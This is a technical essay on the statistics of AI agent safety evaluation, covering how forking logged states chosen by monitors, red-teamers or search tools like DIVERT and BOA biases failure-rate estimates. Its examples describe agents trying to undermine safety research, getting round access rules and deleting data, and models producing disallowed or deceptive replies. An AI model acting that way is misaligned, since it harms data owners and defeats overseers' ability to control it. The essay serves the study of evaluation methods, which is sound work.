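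Inherited context is part of the state, so it belongs in an estimate of h(s). It becomes a problem when someone takes the result as the model's general behaviour. According to Anthropic's system card, outside testers gave Claude Mythos Preview transcripts that already contained small attempts to undermine safety research. The later of two test versions of the model continued the attempt in 7% of cases. In tests that started without such a history, the testers saw no attempts. They noted that a model would have to start undermining research before it could encounter such a transcript in real use.

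### Comparing models on one model's failures

Anthropic also ran other Claude models from points in the incident transcripts just before the original model took a harmful step. Of the nine models, Mythos 5 was the least likely to hold back on its own transcript, at about 23%, and Opus 4.7 was the least likely on its own, at about 17%. On the internal research model's transcript, that model and two others were near 0%.

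Part of this is the handicap a model has on states picked for its own failures, as described in the previous section. If evaluators pick states where model A failed, A's forks fail at a rate of E[h_A²] / E[h_A], and B's forks at a rate of E[h_A h_B] / E[h_A]. When the two models have the same average squared failure chance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that B's rate is lower than A's unless both models have the same failure chance in every state.

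Suppose B fails from 10% of openly suspicious states and 20% of quietly dangerous ones, the reverse of A, and is otherwise identical. Both models have an overall failure rate of 0.398%. When the states come from A's failed runs, A fails 12.6% of the time and B fails 10.1%. When they come from B's failed runs, B fails 12.6% of the time and A fails 10.1%. Each model therefore looks about 20% safer than the other when tested on the other's failures, even though the two are equally safe overall.

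Anthropic's other tests suggest that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 placed low on their own transcripts for different reasons. In simulated hacking exercises that each model started from scratch, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, the most of the eight models tested, so selection alone doesn't explain its poor result on its own transcript. Opus 4.7 did so in 22% of runs and the newer Opus 5 in 31%. But when they continued the Opus 4.7 transcript, Opus 5 held back nearly half the time and Opus 4.7 only 17% of the time. Anthropic doesn't trust the exact ranking from the simulated exercises, which, among other problems, use an automated tester that tries to provoke harm. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to rank models by how they continue a transcript chosen because one of them behaved badly in it.

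The comparison is more convincing when it uses failures from both models. For the destructive-action test described earlier, Anthropic used sessions from both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, including the one built from its own failures, where selection works against it. The size of its advantage depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. For another test in that system card, Anthropic filtered the prompts for cases where Opus 4.6 tended to invent missing tools or files, and warned that this selection put Opus 4.6 at a disadvantage.

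### Choosing states by pilot forks

Evaluators who don't want to rely on one logged ending may run a few pilot forks from each state and study the states that fail most. Counting those pilot forks in the final results causes the same problem as counting the logged ending that led evaluators to choose a state.

If 1,000 states all have h = 0.05 and each is forked 10 times in a pilot, 11 or 12 of them will show three or more failures by chance. The pilot failure rate among these is about 31%, but fresh forks from the same states fail 5% of the time, so an evaluator who relied on the pilot could easily believe that they are unusually dangerous. About two times in three, the state with the most pilot failures will have failed in at least 4 of its 10 forks, although its failure chance is also 5%.

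This fall from an extreme first measurement to a more ordinary second one is called regression to the mean. The overestimate is often called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize. The size of the fall depends on how much of the outcome is luck. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) studies when a system overseeing an agent should let it carry on, intervene or quit. The experiments restarted agents from logged points in simulated text worlds and tried each option once. Repeating the two main options five times at 144 of the points changed which option came out best at 4.2% of points in one world and 8.3% in the other, mostly where the options were nearly tied. A single try was enough there because the outcomes varied little, but whether a rare failure occurs in a single try is nearly all luck.

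Evaluators can remove this bias by sample splitting, which means choosing states with one batch of forks and estimating the failure rate with another. Given the state, the second batch is independent of the first, so the luck that got a state chosen doesn't affect the estimate.

Bürger and colleagues analyzed this bias in their study of written reasoning. To measure the influence of a factor, such as a patient's sex in a medical diagnosis, they compared how often the model gave a certain answer with and without the factor in the prompt. They then scored only the factors with a large enough estimated influence. Near the cut-off, the factors that passed tended to be ones whose influence they had overestimated by chance. Because they divided by this estimate to compute the score, the score came out too low, and the model's reasoning looked less informative than it was. In their simulations,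 this error was large near the cut-off. They removed it by drawing 1,000 samples to choose the factors and another 1,000 to compute the score, which left only much smaller errors from the division and from capping the score at one.

Splitting doubled the number of samples. For one medical dataset, the full design would have needed about 23 million pieces of written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues first drew only 200 samples without each factor and dropped the factors that seemed to have almost no influence, which usually reduced the sampling needed two- to fivefold. This screening had up to a 9% chance of dropping a factor whose true influence was exactly at the cut-off.

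Splitting can take much less compute with forks, because only the chosen states need a second batch. Suppose the evaluators in the running example run 10 pilot forks from each of the 1,830 flagged states and keep the states with at least three failures. About 261 states qualify, nearly all of them openly suspicious. Running 10 fresh forks from each adds 2,610 forks to the 18,300 already run, an increase of 14%.

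The pilot forks from those 261 states fail 35% of the time, and the fresh forks fail 19.9% of the time. Developers who tested a worthless patch on these states without running a second batch from the old agent would see the failure rate fall by 43%. Fresh forks from the old agent remove this false improvement, but their failure rate is still 50 times the overall rate, because the selected states include truly dangerous ones as well as ones whose pilot forks failed by chance.

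## Choosing the step, and counting each run once

In the running example, each run has a single logged state. A real run has a state at every step, and its chance of failure changes between steps, so the result also depends on which step the evaluators fork from.

In the 1,000 openly suspicious runs, the agent has written a note saying it will look for a way round the access rules. Suppose 750 of these agents give up, and the other 250 find a working password and draft a command to delete the data. Of the 250, 200 run the command. Forks taken just after the draft fail 80% of the time, compared with 20% for forks taken at the note and 0.398% for forks taken at the start of the task. All three figures are correct for the same run. Later forks fail more often because fewer runs get that far. Multiplying the failure chance by the number of runs that reach the step gives 200 failures at both the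 note and the draft.

Forking late does not change the average failure chance if evaluators fork every run at the same step. The failure chance at any step is the average of the failure chances one step later, taken over everything the agent might do next. Forking every run at step 20 therefore gives the same 0.398% average as forking at step 5, as long as evaluators include runs that have already ended and score them by their outcomes. The average changes when they choose the step based on a run's content.

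Suppose a perfect monitor picked the most dangerous step of every run. At most 2% of runs can reach a state with a failure chance of at least 20%, because otherwise more than 0.398% of runs would fail. Applying the same limit at every level of danger shows that the average failure chance at the chosen steps can't exceed p(1 + ln(1/p)), where p is the overall failure rate. Here that limit is 2.6%, or 6.5 times the true rate. Runs that ended well add to the excess. For example, 50 agents drafted the command and never ran it, but forks from their drafts still fail 80% of the time.

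Road-safety researchers have a similar difficulty with near misses. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, note that many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that the relationship between near misses and crashes changes with the threshold. They consider such measures reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

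Multiplying pass rates measured at separate steps can underestimate how often an agent completes a dangerous task. Suppose that in a tenth of runs the agent is intent on completing the task and passes both of its milestones, and in the rest it passes neither. Testing each milestone separately with a fresh agent gives a pass rate of 10% for each. Multiplying these rates gives 1%, but 10% of runs complete the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that limits on average pass rates are not enough. Forking logged states avoids the problem, because a state logged at the second milestone includes whatever got the agent past the first.

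### Runs with many flags

A monitor that reads every step can flag the same run repeatedly. Suppose it flags run A 40 times, always at a state with h = 0.01, and run B once, at a state with h = 0.5. The average h is 2.2% over the 41 flagged states but 25.5% over the two runs. The overall failure rate counts each run once, so an evaluator can't estimate it by simply pooling the flags.

The gap follows the covariance identity from earlier, with the number of flags n in place of the selection probability. If h is the average failure chance over a run's flagged states, then

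average per flag − average per run = Cov(n, h) / E[n]

Pooling makes the agent look safer when the heavily flagged runs are the harmless ones, as in this example. If run A had h = 0.5 and run B had h = 0.01, the average per flag would be 48.8%, while the average per run would still be 25.5%.

Long runs collect more flags because they have more steps. If a monitor falsely flags 1% of steps, a harmless run of 1,800 steps gets 18 flags on average and a harmless run of 30 steps gets 0.3, so the long run supplies 60 times as many states. Noisy runs also supply a large share of the states, because a suspicious sentence stays in the agent's context and a monitor that rereads the context may flag it again at every later step.

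Keeping one flag per run removes only part of this length bias. At the same false-alarm rate, the 1,800-step run is almost certain to get at least one flag, while the 30-step run has a 26% chance. The flagged runs still include too many long ones, so their failure rate needs to be combined with the failures among runs that were never flagged.

### Forking at the first flag

Every run either gets a first flag or finishes without one. Evaluators can therefore fork each flagged run at its first flag only, and use

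P(failure) = P(flagged) × mean h at first flag + P(failure with no flag)

In the running example, with its original monitor, this is 1.83% × 9.07% + 0.232% = 0.398%. The total doesn't depend on how sensitive the monitor is. The strict threshold gives 0.122% + 0.276% and the loose one gives 0.230% + 0.168%, both of which also come to 0.398%. A looser monitor raises its first flags earlier, which moves failures from the second term to the first.

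That last term can't be estimated from forks of flagged states. Someone has to check how the unflagged runs ended, or at least a random sample of them, and 1,000 such runs would contain only two or three failures. Runs that fail before their first flag also belong in this term, such as a run where the monitor raises its first alarm after the data has gone.

The rule also requires the monitor to decide at each step without seeing what comes later. Otherwise the hindsight bias from the previous section returns. If a monitor reads the finished logs and flags only the 398 failed runs, whose forks fail 12.6% of the time, the last term is zero and the formula gives 0.05%, about an eighth of the true rate. Forking at the last flag also breaks this rule, since nobody can tell which flag is the last until the run ends.

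### Why adding up every flag counts failures repeatedly

It is tempting to use all the flags by adding up h over every flagged state and dividing by the number of runs. But the forks from a run's first flag already include everything that could happen after its second. A run that fails after five flags therefore counts as five failures on average:

expected sum of h over all flags = expected number of flags that precede a failure

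Suppose the monitor flags each of the 800 openly suspicious runs five times before anything decisive happens, so that h is 0.20 at all five flags. Summing over all flags then gives 806 failures instead of 166. Adding the 232 failures from unflagged runs gives an overall rate of 1.04%, about 2.6 times too high.

Nuclear regulators faced this problem decades ago. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), the programme's analysts examined about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 "precursors", events such as a loss of outside power that could form part of an accident. For each, they estimated a conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would lead to severe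 damage to the reactor core. This probability is the equivalent of h(s), but it came from a model of the plant instead of repeated trials. The analysts combined these probabilities into an estimated 2.3 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years.

Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, showed that the sum of these probabilities overestimates the rate of severe core damage. For example, suppose a core is damaged only if outside power fails in a year when the backup generator is broken. Power fails in 10% of years and the generator is broken in 2%, independently, so the true rate is 0.2% a year. Each power failure is a precursor with a 2% chance of core damage, so power failures contribute 0.2% a year on average. Each broken generator is a precursor with a 10% chance, so broken generators contribute another 0.2%. The sum is twice the true rate because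 both precursors count the same accidents. Summing over states flagged by two monitors can likewise count an agent's deletion twice, if one monitor flags the discovery of a password, the other flags talk of evading the rules, and the deletion needs both.

A second kind of double counting came from Three Mile Island itself. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, objected that the NRC's study added an actual accident to estimated probabilities for events that had ended well. Basin and colleagues thought this raised the estimate only slightly. They noted that the analysts could have reached a lower figure by treating just the first part of the accident as the precursor and the rest as failures that might not have happened. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor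 accidents in nuclear power*, agree that giving the accident a probability of 1 over-counts, since a valve that stuck open could have closed.

With forks, this error occurs if evaluators count a flagged run as 1 when its log ends in failure and as h, the state's chance of failure, when it doesn't. A state that should contribute h then contributes h + (1 − h)h on average, which is nearly 2h when h is small. Across the 1,830 flagged runs, this gives about 299 failures instead of 166. Evaluators can use either the logged endings or the forks, but they have to treat every flagged run the same way.

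Such a sum has other errors besides double counting. *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* (Travers, 1998) gives the NRC's annual index, which is the summed probabilities divided by reactor-years. From 1992 to 1997 the index averaged 1.3 per 100,000 reactor-years, while the plants' own risk studies averaged 6.2. The index was just over a fifth of the studies' figure, even though double counting pushes it up. Travers also lists omissions, including accident scenarios that the models did not cover and events that had not occurred. Rough agreement between the two figures therefore couldn't confirm either, and the NRC used its index mainly to follow trends. Its report for 2017 no longer compares the two, because such comparisons "were widely deemed to be inappropriate".

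These methods are hard to check because nobody knows the true rate of core damage. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, used simulation instead. Martz (1998), in *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, applied the plain sum and three alternatives to real events from 1990 to 1993, but could compare them only with one another. Agent evaluators can check their methods more easily. They can choose a fairly common failure, run the agent many times from the start to measure how often it occurs, and compare that rate with their method's estimate.

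Evaluators can use every flag by stopping each fork at its next flag and counting only the failures before it. The forks then don't overlap, so their failure counts can be added. The NRC's index treats long-lasting faults similarly. In an example from the NRC report for 2017, analysts discover in June 2011 a fault that has existed since September 2007, and they enter its risk separately for each year from 2008 to 2011. Each entry covers at most a year of exposure, so the repeated entries reflect how long the plant was at risk.

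### Why more forks can't replace more states

Once evaluators have restored a state, forking it again is usually easier than restoring another. But forks from one state share its failure chance, so they provide less information than forks from different runs. If evaluators draw m flagged runs at random and fork each k times at its first flag, the variance of the estimated flagged-state failure rate is

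Var(h)/m + E[h(1 − h)]/(mk)

The first term comes from which states happened to be drawn, and the second from the randomness of the forks. Extra forks per state shrink only the second. In the running example, Var(h) is 0.0095 among the flagged states and E[h(1 − h)] is 0.0729. The table shows the standard error of the 9.07% estimate for several designs. The first three designs use 1,000 forks each.

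| States | Forks per state | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 3.1 |

A sample of ten states contains four or five openly suspicious ones on average. If it happens to contain two, the estimate will be about 4%, and if it contains seven, about 14%, however many times the evaluators fork each state. Unlimited forks from ten states give an estimate no more precise than one fork from each of 87 states.

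An evaluator who treats 1,000 forks from ten states as 1,000 independent trials will report a standard error of 0.9 points when the real one is 3.2. Forks from several steps of the same run are not independent either, because those states share a history. In this calculation, m is the number of different runs, so 40 forks from the 40 flags of run A count as one.

Small samples are most dangerous when a few states account for most of the risk. In the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, Hunter (2025) attributes about 65% of the total risk from 74 precursors over ten years to two of them. An analyst who studied a random half of the 74 would miss both about a quarter of the time, and studying that half more closely would not reveal the omission.

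Several forks per state can still make sense when restoring is expensive, for example because each replay needs checking. For a fixed budget, the best number of forks per state is

k = √(cost of restoring a state / cost of a fork × E[h(1 − h)] / Var(h))

In the running example, that is about three forks per state if restoring a state takes as much compute as running one fork, and about nine if it takes ten times as much.

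## When people or search procedures pick the states

Evaluators can rerun a monitor on all 100,000 logged states to see which ones it flags. If the flags vary between runs, they can rerun it many times to estimate each state's selection probability. They can't do this with a red-teamer, because she follows no recorded rule. She reads some logs, pursues whatever looks promising and stops when she has enough. If she repeated the exercise, she would choose differently, if only because she would remember the first attempt.

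She also uses knowledge from outside the log. If she remembers that engineers recently gave a live database a new name that makes it look like a test copy, she can find dangerous states that the monitor misses. Because she is looking for failures, her choices follow h(s) as closely as her skill allows.

Suppose a red-teamer picks 50 states to fork: 30 openly suspicious, 15 quietly dangerous and 5 ordinary. Forks from these states fail 15.0% of the time, about 38 times the overall rate of 0.398%. A colleague who tests the same agent but picks 10 openly suspicious states and 40 ordinary ones gets a failure rate of 4.1%. Judging by these rates alone, the two would seem to have tested very different agents. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming success rates often can't support the conclusions people draw about which system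 is safer.

The forks don't show how large a correction the 15.0% needs. If the log had held 10,000 openly suspicious states instead of 1,000, she could have picked the same 50 states and seen the same failures, but the overall rate would have been 2.19%. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives a mathematical example of the same problem, in which two populations of scores pass through different filters and produce identical samples, although 90% of scores lie below 0.9 in one population and 81.9% in the other.

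### Gini and Galvani's sample of Italy

Survey statisticians call this kind of choice purposive selection. Langel and Tillé (2011) define it in *Corrado Gini, a pioneer in balanced sampling and inequality theory* as any method in which the selection probabilities are unknown or some units have no chance of being selected. The classic case is a sample of the 1921 Italian census, which Gini and Galvani (1929) describe in *Di una applicazione del metodo rappresentativo all'ultimo censimento italiano della popolazione*.

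In November 1926, Italy's statistical institute needed the rooms that held more than 8 million household census forms. It decided to keep about 15% of the forms as a national sample and destroy the rest. The forms were already sorted by area, so Gini and Galvani chose among 214 districts. They calculated that 29 districts drawn at random would have only about an 8% chance of matching the national mean income to within 1.5%, and decided to choose by judgement instead.

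They ranked the districts by birth rate, took every tenth one and added a few to represent the cities and regions. This sample matched the national birth rate very well but was far off on other traits. They then added and swapped districts by hand, checking seven averages as they went: births, deaths, marriages, farm work, the share of people living in built-up areas, income and altitude. The final 29 districts came within 1.5% of the national figure on four of these averages and within 10% on all seven.

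Gini and Galvani then checked features they hadn't matched. Population density was off by 11.46%, and the sample contained none of the most crowded districts, such as Naples and Milan. Of the 36 correlations between nine traits, including the seven matched ones, 32 were off by more than 10% and 16 by more than 100%. They concluded that matching seven averages had not guaranteed adequate agreement on other averages, let alone on the spread of the traits or the relations between them.

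Neyman (1934) explained in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* that matching a sample to the population on one trait, such as the birth rate, helps estimate another quantity, such as income, only if the two are related. Gini and Galvani's estimate also requires that relationship to be linear. Neyman plotted income against birth rate for the Italian districts and found that the relationship was far from linear. In general, he wrote, nobody can test such assumptions without the extensive survey that the sample was meant to replace. With a random sample, a statistician can state how often the method will be wrong by more than a given amount, whatever the population looks like.

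Neyman also objected to choosing so few districts when some had about a million people. He compared it to betting £100 on one game instead of making a hundred £1 bets. For a 15% sample, he thought about 3,000 small units much safer than 30 large ones. By the same reasoning, forking many states once is safer than forking a few states many times. Gini and Galvani had noted in a footnote that drawing randomly from Italy's 8,354 communes would have worked better than drawing districts randomly. The low 8% chance that put them off random sampling therefore came largely from using such large units.

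An evaluator can make the same mistake by choosing "typical" runs. Suppose she picks 1,000 states by hand and makes sure that exactly 1% are openly suspicious, as in the full log. The other 990 look ordinary. If she leaves out the database runs because they seem too unusual, none of the 990 is quietly dangerous, and forks give a failure rate of 0.299%. If she includes those runs because they seem interesting, and 50 of the 990 are quietly dangerous as a result, the rate is 0.794%. Both samples match the log on the trait she checked, but the true rate is 0.398%.

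Choosing a sample to match the population average can also leave out the extremes. Langel and Tillé cite the statistician Frank Yates, who noted that purposive balancing favours units close to the average, so the sample varies less than the population. An evaluator who matches the average run length by picking runs of about that length will miss the very long ones, which may be where the agent fails.

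### DIVERT

Software can also pick the states. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) presents DIVERT, which tests customer-service agents in conversation with a simulated user. DIVERT runs complete conversations and saves a snapshot before each user message. A language model then reads a conversation and picks the user message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most. DIVERT generates three replacements meant to keep the user's goal, chooses the one least similar to the original, and continues the conversation from the snapshot with that message. It works through the conversations in turn to avoid favouring those that failed.

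Nakash and colleagues report failures per 100,000 tokens the agent generates and the number of tasks with at least one failure. The table compares two ways of allocating 250 conversations across 50 airline tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the agent. The failure counts are the published failures per token multiplied by the published number of tokens.

| Conversations per task | Agent tokens | Failures | Failures per 100,000 tokens | Tasks with a failure |
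|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five full | 903,000 | 140 (56%) | 15.5 | 40 |
| One full, four branches | 752,000 | 143 (57%) | 19.0 | 42 |

Branching found 23% more failures per token, but almost the same share of conversations failed. Nearly all of the gain came from reusing the beginnings of conversations, so the branches used fewer tokens. This helps someone looking for bugs with a limited number of tokens. But failures per token can rise even when the agent fails no more often, so it doesn't measure the failure rate. Neither does the number of tasks with a failure, which counts a task once however often the agent fails at it and goes up with the number of attempts.

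The 57% is close to the rate from full conversations, but this doesn't show that DIVERT's choices of states cause little bias in general. When an agent fails in 56% of conversations, no choice of states can raise the rate by more than a factor of 1.8. In the running example, the limit is a factor of 251. DIVERT also changes the state before continuing by adding a message written to challenge the agent. The agent may be much more or less likely to fail after that message than after the replies users normally send.

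One of the paper's comparisons is closer to plain forking. Nakash and colleagues gave each task 12 conversations and averaged the results over airline, retail and telecom tasks. With 12 full conversations, the agent failed 13.6 times per 100,000 tokens and at least once in 78 tasks. When they replaced four of the 12 with forks from the chosen points and let the simulated user continue naturally, failures per 100,000 tokens rose to 15.1. The number of tasks with a failure fell to 75, because these forks could only continue from points the agent had already reached. When they also used the rewritten user messages, the figures were 16.2 and 81.

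### BOA

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, argue that evaluators should search an agent's possible runs instead of sampling them. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a run gives the probability of the whole run. Their system, BOA, starts from one prompt and builds a tree of possible runs, four tokens at a time, carrying out the agent's tool calls along the way. It explores widely at first, then goes deeper into the branches that a judge model rates as most dangerous.

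BOA ignores runs that are too unlikely. A run of n tokens is "in budget" if its probability is at least a chosen fraction ε of the average probability of the first n tokens in runs sampled from the agent. The safety score for the prompt is

safety score = total probability of safe in-budget runs / total probability of all in-budget runs

One minus this score gives a failure rate only for in-budget runs from one prompt. Suppose the safe in-budget runs have a total probability of 0.30 and the unsafe ones 0.01. The score is 0.30/0.31, or 97%, which implies a failure rate of 3.2%. The remaining 0.69 is spread over runs that are each too unlikely to count. If 5% of that remainder is unsafe, the agent fails 4.5% of the time on this prompt. The omission could matter for long tasks, because a long run can be worded in so many ways that each has a tiny probability.

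In their experiments, Lin and colleagues instead describe the score as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labels safe. The two definitions can give very different scores when a search deliberately seeks out unsafe runs. If BOA explores ten safe runs with a total probability of 0.30 and ten unsafe runs with a total of 0.01, the fraction is 50%, but the probability-weighted score is 0.30/0.31, or about 97%.

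Lin and colleagues tested four older open models on 72 prompts. To choose them, they first ran each model once per prompt, always taking the most likely next token, and picked prompts on which all the models were safe, all were unsafe, or the models differed. On the prompts where every model had looked safe, Llama-3.1 70B had an average score of 0.88, so BOA found unsafe runs that the single run had missed. Its average over all 72 prompts was 0.52, but this figure depends on how many prompts of each kind Lin and colleagues included. It doesn't estimate how often the model would be safe in ordinary use, because the prompts aren't in their natural proportions and the score doesn't cover the runs outside the budget.

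### What hand-picked forks establish

If a fork from a faithfully restored state fails, the agent can fail from that state, no matter how the red-teamer found it. Fresh forks from the same state also give an unbiased estimate of how often the agent fails from there. For example, if 12 of 40 fail, the estimate is 30%.

Evaluators can also use hand-picked states to put a lower bound on the overall failure rate if they know how common those states are. If one state in a log of 100,000 runs has a 30% chance of failure, the failure rate over the log is at least 3 in a million. The red-teamer's 50 picks together contribute 7.5 expected failures, which raises the bound to 75 in a million.

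She can do much better by turning a find into a description that others can search for. Suppose a search for the renamed database turns up all 1,000 quietly dangerous runs. Evaluators draw 200 of them at random, fork each once and see 20 failures. The failure rate for this kind of state is then about 10%, and the overall rate is at least

1,000/100,000 × 10% = 0.1%

The 95% interval for the 10% estimate runs from 6.6% to 14.9%, and using the lower end gives a more cautious bound of 0.066%. Evaluators have to draw the 200 states at random from the 1,000, because the ones the red-teamer would pick may be the most dangerous. The bound applies to ordinary use only if the log represents ordinary use.

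### Scoring followed by a lottery

Evaluators can use a red-teamer's insight and still know the selection probabilities if she scores the states and they then draw states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the recorded scores. She can therefore base her scores on hunches or outside knowledge without explaining them.

Nobody can read 100,000 logs, so the evaluators first draw 5,000 states at random for her to score. They then fork each high-scoring state with probability 0.8 and each low-scoring state with probability 0.1. A state's selection probability is the product of the two steps:

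- High score: 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04
- Low score: 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

Suppose that, among the 5,000 states, she gives high scores to 45 of the 50 openly suspicious ones, 30 of the 50 quietly dangerous ones and 100 ordinary ones. The lottery selects about 622 states, and about 10 of their forks fail. Forking 622 states chosen with equal probability would produce two or three failures. Weighting each fork by the inverse of its state's selection probability gives the correct overall failure rate on average, though a single estimate would typically be off by about half the true rate.

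If a researcher scores logged states by how dangerous they look and uses the scores to set each state's probability of selection, low-scoring states still need a real chance of being picked, because she will give some dangerous states low scores. She also has to fix her scores before the draw and accept the result. If she swaps out a state that looks dull, the recorded probabilities no longer describe the selection.

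Redrawing the whole sample until it looks balanced, which statisticians call rejective sampling, causes the same problem. *In Search of the Most Balanced Sampling Design* (2026) notes that this method doesn't necessarily preserve the planned selection probabilities. Newer designs balance a random sample on chosen traits while keeping those probabilities exact. Evaluators who want a good spread of tasks and run lengths can use these instead of adjusting the sample by hand.

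### Reference samples for unknown selection

If a red-teamer has already picked the states, evaluators can try to estimate the selection probabilities. They draw a random reference sample from the same log, record the same traits for both sets of states, and model which traits made a state more likely to be picked. *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (Beresovsky, Gershunskaya and Savitsky, 2023) compares several ways of doing this.

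One approach stacks the two samples together. Among stacked states with the same traits, let z be the share that comes from the red-teamer's picks, and let r be the known probability of entering the reference sample. Then

e(s) = r × z / (1 − z)

Suppose the evaluators compare the red-teamer's 50 picks with 1,000 reference states, so r = 0.01, and record only whether each state is openly suspicious. Thirty of the picks and 10 of the reference states are openly suspicious. For these states z is 30/40, or 0.75, and the estimated selection probability is 0.03, which is correct because she picked 30 of the 1,000 openly suspicious states in the full pool. The other 20 picks and 990 reference states look ordinary, so the estimate for ordinary-looking states is about 0.0002.

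Reweighting the forks with these probabilities lowers the estimated overall failure rate from 15.0% to 7.65%, which is still 19 times the true rate. The correction treats her 20 ordinary-looking picks as typical of all 99,000 ordinary-looking states, but she knew about the renamed database when she chose them, so 15 of those picks are dangerous.

The method assumes that, among states with the same recorded traits, the chance of being picked is unrelated to whether a fork fails. In this example, that assumption holds if the evaluators also record whether the run used the renamed database, and the estimate becomes 0.398%. The method also assumes that every kind of state has some chance of being picked. Beresovsky and colleagues point out that this second assumption is harder to satisfy when the traits are more detailed, because some small groups may barely appear in one of the samples. Recording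 more of the red-teamer's reasons therefore makes the first assumption more plausible but the second less plausible.

Researchers use reference samples in much the same way to study car crashes. One US research network collects detailed medical data on crash victims at major trauma centres and tends to recruit people with severe injuries. In *Robust Model-based Inference for Non-Probability Samples*, Rafei, Elliott and Flannagan (2022) warn that the network's data may therefore overstate the risk of injury, and they use a probability sample of crashes to adjust the data.

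Surveys usually need this method because the reference sample lacks the outcome of interest. But evaluators can fork their reference states to observe the outcome and test the correction. If the overall rate were 7.65%, one fork from each of the 1,000 reference states would produce about 77 failures. In the example, they would see about four. That is too few to estimate the overall rate precisely, but far enough below 77 to show that the model of the red-teamer's choices is wrong.

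## Measured differences between selected and representative starting points

The running example's distortions, such as the factor of 23 among flagged states, follow from invented failure chances. The most direct evidence from real models is OpenAI's deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues compared uniformly sampled conversations with conversations that OpenAI had picked because earlier models misbehaved in them, and checked both against what happened after release.

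### How the simulation works

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They sampled conversation openings uniformly and had a candidate model write the next reply, so each reply is a one-turn fork.

A language model graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as lying about tools. After the new model's release, the same grader graded its real replies. The forecast and real rates both count replies, so long conversations count more than short ones. The conversations exclude business accounts, developers' own applications and chats with attached files, so the real rates don't cover that traffic.

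The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They revised them on 20 April, after the release, because they had made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April.

The comparison set is OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. Its error rates do not represent average traffic, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI chose the conversations based on how they ended with older models, not the model being tested. The set covers nine of the 20 categories.

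### The size of the gap

The table shows GPT-5.4's results in those nine categories. The ratio is the failure rate on Challenging Prompts divided by the rate in real use. The last three columns give failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Ratio to real use | Real use | Estimate from rescaled prompts | Simulation forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 1,230 | 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 |
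| Self-harm | 1.3% | 350 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 330 | 63.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 280 | 12.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 180 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 150 | 39.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| Other sexual content | 6.7% | 60 | 110.2 | 53.9 | 92.1 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0 | 11.4 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

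In seven categories, the selected prompts overstate the real rate by factors of 60 to 1,230. These factors are larger than the 32 for forks from failed runs in the running example, mainly because the real failures are rarer. The violence prompts fail 16.9% of the time, not much more than the example's 12.6%, but violence in real use is about 29 times rarer than the example's failures.

The other safeguards around the model in real use can't explain much of the gap. Before release, OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 without those safeguards on representative conversations and estimated that 0.047% of replies would break its harassment policy. On Challenging Prompts the figure was 21%, about 450 times as high.

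In the two remaining categories, the selected prompts produced no failures, although GPT-5.4 did fail in real use. A set built from old failures can give too high or too low a failure rate for a newer model that fails on different requests.

A single type of request can also skew the results from a small selected set. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 failed on 13.2% of the hate prompts, more than twice GPT-5.4's rate. It traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, which do not break its policies.

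### Rescaling the selected prompts

Nobody would forecast that a fifth of ChatGPT's replies will be harassment, so Williams and colleagues converted the Challenging Prompts results into realistic rates before comparing forecasts. For each category, they fitted

log q = α log x + β

where x is a model's failure rate on Challenging Prompts and q is its rate in real use. They fitted α and β to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's x to estimate its q. Before taking logarithms they added half a failure and half a success to each count, so that a zero would not make the formula break down.

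This rescaling corrects for selection. When α = 1, it divides every selected rate by the same constant. In the running example, evaluators would divide all future failure rates among flagged states by 23. For other values of α, the factor changes with the rate. The method requires the real rates of earlier models, which come from representative samples, but not selection probabilities. It also assumes that the relationship between selected and real rates will hold for the next model.

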